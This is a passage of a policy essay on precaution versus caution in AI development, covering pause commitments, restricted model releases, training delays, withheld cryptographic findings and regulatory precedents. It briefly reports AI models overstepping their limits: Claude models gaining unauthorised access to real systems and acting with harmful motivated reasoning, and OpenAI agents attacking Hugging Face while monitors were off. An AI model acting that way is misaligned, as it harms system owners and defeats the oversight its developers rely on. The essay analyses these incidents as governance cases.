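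Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading without agreeing that the company should pause, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular rule about pausing.

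Anthropic did weaken its commitment to pause, as critics charge. Saying it did so "quietly" is less fair in the case of the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length.

Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits are so large. He says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, partly to attract staff. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

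That last promise does not depend on competitors, but its condition for stopping is hard to meet. Anthropic's leaders would have to conclude that AI cannot be built safely, whereas under the 2023 commitment a lack of adequate safeguards was enough.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. If even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the safety improvements don't make up for the racing. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees but thinks the leader has more influence.

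A different objection concerns who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he proposed to slow. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic alone estimate the marginal risk of its own models, especially when the estimate could justify a profitable release, though it does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

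### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Anthropic had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, so the hazard was well established. It was less clear how much damage attackers would do if the model were public, and how quickly defenders could repair the flaws. Anthropic tied wider access to such models to better safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It could therefore lift the restriction without first working out how much harm a release without those safeguards would have done.

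When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Laboratory attacks had shown that these abilities were real, but OpenAI could not know how well its safeguards would withstand millions of users, or whether defenders would benefit more than attackers. "At first" implies that access will widen, but leaves the conditions for this unspecified.

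Both restrictions are cautionary. They also kept much of the benefit, because defenders could use the restricted abilities while most attackers could not.

### Pauses in training

Anthropic paused some of its training in late summer 2026, after its models had attacked real computers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four, the testers had switched off cyber safeguards to measure the models' abilities.

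Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI had also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning.

Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure is an established hazard, and it is fairly clear when it has been fixed, because engineers can check whether a test environment still reaches the internet. The faults in the models are harder to resolve because, although Anthropic had seen both before, nobody can yet predict when training will produce them or show that a correction will last.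 Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR, which might help explain these incidents without solving either of those problems.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore a good example of the cautionary action that the policy allows.

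Anthropic's reasons for the delay combine a familiar hazard, the theft of model weights, with a worry about alignment that includes harms science has not settled. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is better than a fixed period because the end depends partly on results. But outsiders cannot check whether the company should be satisfied without knowing its standard.

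Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay was real restraint, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. A reply argued that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. Some evidence also points to a real change in priorities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

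The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show that the delay caused the rise or that a longer delay would do the company no harm, but it does not support the idea that the market makes even a short pause impossible.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version without waiting for competitors, as a precaution against runaway acceleration. Two weeks may be enough to notice obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to complete a study that would settle whether a model is safe to use in this way.

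### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

Developers can also restrict access to findings made with a model. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

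The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders know very little about the size of the danger, and official statements did little to clarify it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if attacks are possible in principle but not yet practical on a large scale.

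This is a case for caution because the companies and the government know that the weaknesses exist, and it is clear how someone could use broken cryptography to read secrets or forge a signature. The main uncertainties are how soon someone else will find the same weaknesses and how much damage could result.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published similar findings, describing an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped other researchers without giving attackers an immediate target. The December findings affect cryptography that people rely on now, which is a good reason to keep them secret, even though they may be just as interesting scientifically.

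Secrecy helps only until others make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could well do so. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and here it supports acting quickly more than publishing the method, which would still save an attacker time.

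The statement gives no condition for lifting the restriction. The natural one is that the vulnerable systems have been replaced. The companies support a faster move to the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most other organisations will probably take longer. Even after migration, anyone who had stored intercepted traffic could still read it if the weaknesses allow decryption. The government and the companies need to decide whose migration would be enough to lift the restriction, and which details should stay secret afterwards.

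### Public calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

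*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Amodei compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two would now be very useful for alignment research.

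This is a fair point, because the value of delay depends on learning something in the meantime. But the time had uses besides laboratory research. Companies could have improved their security and governments could have written laws without a more powerful model to study. Amodei himself now wants more time for public deliberation.

A second statement from the Future of Life Institute, in October 2025, went much further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. It said the prohibition should remain until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

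The 2023 proposal called for a pause of at least six months, but that time could pass without anyone learning whether the danger was real. The 2025 proposal is more fully precautionary because it makes lifting the ban depend on scientific agreement and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree, and how they could reach agreement about a system that nobody may build. Research on weaker systems might supply some of the evidence, but critics could reasonably doubt that the results would apply to more capable ones. The ban could then last indefinitely, which its supporters may consider acceptable given what they think is at stake.

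Amodei's November proposal is for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. It does not call for a general halt. The requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every company. Such a law would remove much of the competitive reason not to pause, at least among the companies it covered. Legislators would still have to decide whether an ambiguous test result counts as reaching a threshold.

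## Decision errors that come from confusing the two

A developer that confuses doubt about its model with doubt about the hazard will look for the wrong evidence and may wait too long for it or not long enough. The invented figures in the worked examples roughly illustrate how serious these mistakes can be.

### Demanding proof of a known hazard

A hypothetical developer might decide to add safeguards only once somebody shows that the danger is real, because no terrorist has yet made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Biological weapons exist and some people want them, so the open question is whether this model helps enough to matter. In the misuse example, where there is a 30% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, leaving out the safeguard raises the expected loss from 80 to 300. Proof would have to come from an attack or from an experiment that nobody can run, so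 it is unlikely to arrive in time.

People who demand proof sometimes control the research that could supply it. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the European Environment Agency reports that the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into the fuel until the 1970s. AI developers likewise run most of the tests on their own models, and they may have reasons not to find a problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted on the incentive, and in 2025 the company applied safeguards while still unsure whether a model had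 reached the threshold.

Demanding proof is partly reasonable, because safeguards burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as biologists whose ordinary questions a filter blocks, and a company that acted on every suspicion would never finish adding safeguards. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed this in 1965, in a passage that the Agency quotes. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence" and replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking or burn a fuel they disliked.

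The same holds in the misuse example. The safeguard there is worth using above a probability of about 5.6%. One that removed the same share of the harm at a cost of 450 would be worth using only above 50%, so "more likely than not" would be the right standard for it.

### Holding a release to settle a measurement

A developer can also make the opposite mistake of treating an unclear test result as if the hazard itself were in question and holding the model until the science is settled. If each month of delay causes a loss of 30, the total after three months is 90, already more than the expected loss of 80 from releasing the model immediately with its safeguard.

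Even if the tests end with a perfect answer, there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability, in which case the developer must pay 50 for the safeguard and accept 100 in remaining harm. This adds an expected loss of 45, bringing the total to 135. A perfect answer is worth only 80 − 45 = 35, so a hold of more than about five weeks loses more than it can save.

Biological studies take much longer than that. If Anthropic had held back Claude Opus 4 until it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold, it would have waited at least nine months, a loss of 270 at the invented rate. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's hacking ability in less than four weeks, so a hold could have been worthwhile in that case.

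US regulators chose a safeguard over a ban for nitrites in cured meat. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, explain that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, known carcinogens. But nitrites also prevent botulism, and no single known substitute did everything they do. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. It also began monitoring bacon, and within a year nearly all of it was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

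A hold is easier to defend when the safeguard is not ready or would not survive the release. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights cannot rely on filters, so it should compare the 135 with the 300 it would expect to lose without safeguards. Before any hold, a developer should estimate how much the answer is worth and how long it will take to get, and check whether testing could continue after a protected release.

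### Treating a lack of evidence as a low probability

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) objects that advanced AI poses this kind of novel and highly uncertain risk, and that some forecasts now put its likelihood well above the cut-off. An assessor may give a low figure because a danger is unlikely or because hardly anyone has studied it, and the cut-off does not distinguish between these cases.

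The developer in the unsettled example would make the same mistake if it adopted the sceptics' probability of 0.001 only because nothing bad had happened yet. It would then release the model without the protective measure, and its regret would be 800 if the sceptics were wrong.

Sometimes there is no evidence of harm because nobody looked for it. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the agents were behaving well. Evidence can also be missing because little research into hazards was funded. The European Environment Agency reports that the EU spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and that only about 3% of it went to studying their hazards.

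The value of a negative result depends on how likely the search was to find a real hazard. Suppose the developer gives 30% weight to the view that the hazard is real, and a study that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the study had only a 20% chance of detecting a real hazard, the weight falls to 25.5%, which is still above the 19.6% at which the measure becomes worthwhile. With an 80% chance of detection, the weight falls to 7.9% and the developer can drop the measure.

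Excluding dangers that fall below a probability cut-off is reasonable when people have searched for them thoroughly, and no government can prepare for every conjecture. Assessors should report both their estimate of a danger's probability and the chance that their search would have found the danger if it existed. If-then commitments can cover some of the dangers that a cut-off excludes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that these commitments specify who will act and how, without requiring anyone to predict when action will be needed.

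### Cut-offs with no known link to harm

A numerical cut-off is useful if people know how the number relates to the harm. Toxicologists can often set a safe dose well below the one that injures animals, because a larger dose of most poisons does more damage. But even in toxicology, a margin based on dose alone may offer little protection against chemicals that disrupt development before birth, because the timing of exposure can matter more than the dose.

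A safety margin can also be impossible to test. Researchers studying irradiated food tried to build one in by giving animals food treated with very high doses of radiation, but Hansen and Tickner report that the animals refused to eat it.

One of OpenAI's cut-offs for judging whether a model can help design new biological threats is a score of 0.600 on predicting how variants of a harmless virus shell assemble. Nobody knows whether a model that scores 0.61 is more dangerous than one that scores 0.59, or whether either could help design a weapon. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would look more careful, but OpenAI could not say how much the change had reduced the risk.

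Anthropic's first policy contained several numbers of this kind. Besides the sixfold buffer, it specified using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and a full round of tests every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these numbers because it found that specific methods could go out of date as research advanced, and because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods.

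Raman and colleagues make the best case for setting numerical thresholds anyway. They recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with safety margins wide enough to allow for uncertainty. Fixing a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to wait for the results before deciding what counts as dangerous.

A developer can keep that benefit by using such a cut-off in one direction only. A score above it should lead to more protection or a review, but a score below it should not be enough to clear the model. The European Environment Agency describes a similar asymmetry in Bradford Hill's criteria for causation, where meeting the criteria can be strong evidence of causation but failing to meet them is only weak evidence against it. For a known hazard, a low score on an easy test can still clear a model. For an unsettled hazard, the developer does not know which abilities matter,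 so it should rely more on limits that work whatever the score, such as restricting what the model can access.

### Provisional measures with no way to end

EU food law allows provisional measures, "pending further scientific information", when a harmful effect is possible but scientifically uncertain. If nobody collects that information, a provisional measure can easily become permanent.

The 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4 came without clear terms for ending them. In both cases the uncertainty was about measurement. The lack of such terms does more damage when the hazard itself is unsettled, because testing the next model will not settle it. Anthropic's regular risk reports now provide a date for reviewing safeguards, but they do not specify what result would end one.

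In the unsettled example, the measure wastes 195 on every release if the sceptics are right. The developer would lose 975 over five releases, whereas a conclusive study might have cost 30.

One good reason not to set an automatic end date is that it may arrive before there is enough evidence to decide, and commercial pressure would then favour letting the measure lapse. Another is that a published condition for lifting a safeguard gives staff a target to aim at. But a review date only requires someone to decide again, and the measure can stay in force until they do.

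*A precautionary public health protection strategy*, a paper on power-line magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, treats review and research as implicit in any use of the precautionary principle. It compares early studies of a possible hazard to medical screening, where many initial positive results are false and doctors need further evidence, ideally from more than one source. Anthropic's rule-out tests are screening tests in this sense. A developer that adds a safeguard because of one should therefore say which follow-up study it will run, who will pay for it and when someone will review the decision. It should also say which result would end the safeguard and what will happen if the study is inconclusive.

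### False alarms and missed hazards in regulation

Chemical and drug regulators have a much longer record of acting too early or too late. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and there was later at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

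| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. The table is good evidence that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, since seven times as many of their examples were real risks as were false alarms. It does not give the rate of false alarms among precautionary rules in general, because the cases came from critics rather than a random sample. The 32 disputed cases could also reverse the balance. If regulators had acted in all of them and none of the risks proved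 real, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The evidence on missed hazards has a similar weakness. Most of the European Environment Agency's case studies describe action that came too late, but the first volume contained only such cases. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

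Two of the four false alarms were mistakes of caution, because the hazard was known and the doubt was about how much harm it would do next. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and in 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The other two were mistakes of precaution, because scientists had not settled whether saccharin or irradiated food harmed people at all. Four cases are too few to show which kind of reasoning causes more false alarms.

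Swine flu was the most harmful of the four. After a soldier died of a new strain that resembled the 1918 virus, the government vaccinated about 40 million Americans before suspending the programme that December. By then it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee never properly discussed this, and some members thought distribution would take too long. An AI developer can switch on a filter much faster than a government can vaccinate a country, so it can more easily prepare a safeguard and wait.

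False alarms can also last a long time. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after a review found harmful effects in animals. Hansen and Tickner consider that decision reasonable. But the agency did not allow irradiation of spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe. This delay counts against their suggestion that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly.

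The 28 real risks include heart valve disease from the diet drug Fen-Phen and breast cancer from hormone replacement therapy. The morning sickness drug Bendectin, by contrast, caused an alarm that didn't lead to regulation. Regulators acted on DES, a drug given to pregnant women, soon after doctors linked it to a handful of very rare cancers. This was quick by the standards of the European Environment Agency's case studies, but people had already been harmed. Evidence of harm from AI misuse may rarely be as clear, because investigators would have to work out whether a criminal could have succeeded without the model.

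Regulators also have reasons to overlook a hazard. Hansen and Tickner cite research suggesting that when an agency acknowledges a danger, the public expects it to act and the affected industry may challenge the agency. AI developers face similar incentives and also bear much of the cost of safeguards. So missed hazards are probably the greater danger when a company judges its own model, although the regulatory record cannot show by how much.

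### Does the word "precautionary" weaken the case for action?

Anthropic and OpenAI called their 2025 safeguards precautionary, although "cautious" describes them better. Calling a safeguard precautionary may make it look optional or give governments a reason to wait, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Anthropic admitted that its case for wider action was weak and attributed this to its uncertainty, which would have been the same whatever label it used. No government is known to have declined to act because of the label.

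There is better evidence that people misread scientific doubt when experts describe it vaguely. The Interphone study, which covered 13 countries, reported "suggestions" of a higher risk of one type of brain cancer among the heaviest mobile phone users, but concluded that biases and errors prevented a causal interpretation. On the same day in May 2010, the BBC wrote that there was no proof of a cancer risk, while *The Telegraph* wrote that half an hour of use a day increased the risk. The European Environment Agency blames scientists for not clearly separating evidence of a plausible risk from the much stronger evidence needed to establish a cause. A developer that announces "precautionary" safeguards without saying what it is unsure about risks causing the same confusion.

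In trade law, the category affects how much evidence a country needs and whether its measure must be temporary. World Trade Organization rules normally require "sufficient scientific evidence" for a trade restriction that protects human, animal or plant health. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may act on "available pertinent information", but only provisionally. The Agency places the first standard at roughly 65% to 90% on its scale of evidence and the second at 10% to 33%.

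The label "precautionary" probably affects governments differently depending on their legal system, though the two effects described here are inferences. The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle, so the word may strengthen a case there. *Community-Initiated Breast Cancer and Environment Studies and the Precautionary Principle* describes US chemical rules that required substantial evidence of harm before regulators could act. Officials used to such rules might read "precautionary" as an admission that the evidence is not good enough.

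People can also take a company's words to be more binding than they are. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments, one reader recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, although the company could always revise the policy.

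Actions may matter more than labels. Williams and Freund argue that actually pausing would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act.

Stating the doubt plainly would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could have said that biological weapons are an established danger and that it could not yet tell whether Opus 4 helped novices enough to matter. A government could then act on that danger, for example by tightening the screening of DNA orders, without waiting for the company's next test.

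### When the distinction changes nothing

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that developers need to distinguish caution from precaution, since both often lead to the same safeguard. Boyer-Kassem reports a similar complaint about weak versions of the precautionary principle, which some critics call trivial because nobody claims that certainty is necessary before acting. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* likewise describes a "negative" principle that only rejects the demand for full certainty and prescribes no way of weighing costs and benefits, so precaution in this sense adds little to ordinary prudence.

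The sceptic is right about many safeguards. In the unsettled example, minimax regret, Γ-maximin and expected loss with equal weights all rank releasing with the measure above releasing without it. When a safeguard imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, and the possible harm is very large, nearly any sensible decision rule will support it. Anthropic, for example, did not need to classify its doubt before turning on its biological filters.

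The difference matters more for the burden of proof. Regulators can fairly make a developer show that its model is below the threshold when the hazard is established. If the hazard is unsettled, someone should first have to give reasonable grounds for concern, because otherwise any conjecture could block a release. Under Sweden's 1973 chemical law, regulators first needed only a "scientific suspicion of risk", and the manufacturer then had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was safe.

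The distinction also affects how long a finding stays useful. A test that clears one model provides little evidence about the next, so a developer has to repeat it with each major release. But if researchers established that a disputed route to harm could not work, that finding would apply to every model. Studying the route can therefore be worth much more than its effect on one release would suggest.

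The choice between safeguards and delay can also differ. In the misuse example, a one-month hold that ends with a perfect answer reduces the expected loss only from 80 to 75. In the unsettled example, a hold with a conclusive study also causes a loss of 30, but with equal weights it reduces the expected loss from 702.5 to 635. Part of the difference comes from the larger sums in the second example, and a Bayesian could calculate both results with the same method.

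But the Bayesian would still have to know which study could answer the question. If the developer in the unsettled example spent its 30 on better tests of its own model, it would delay the release and still not know whether the route to harm was real.
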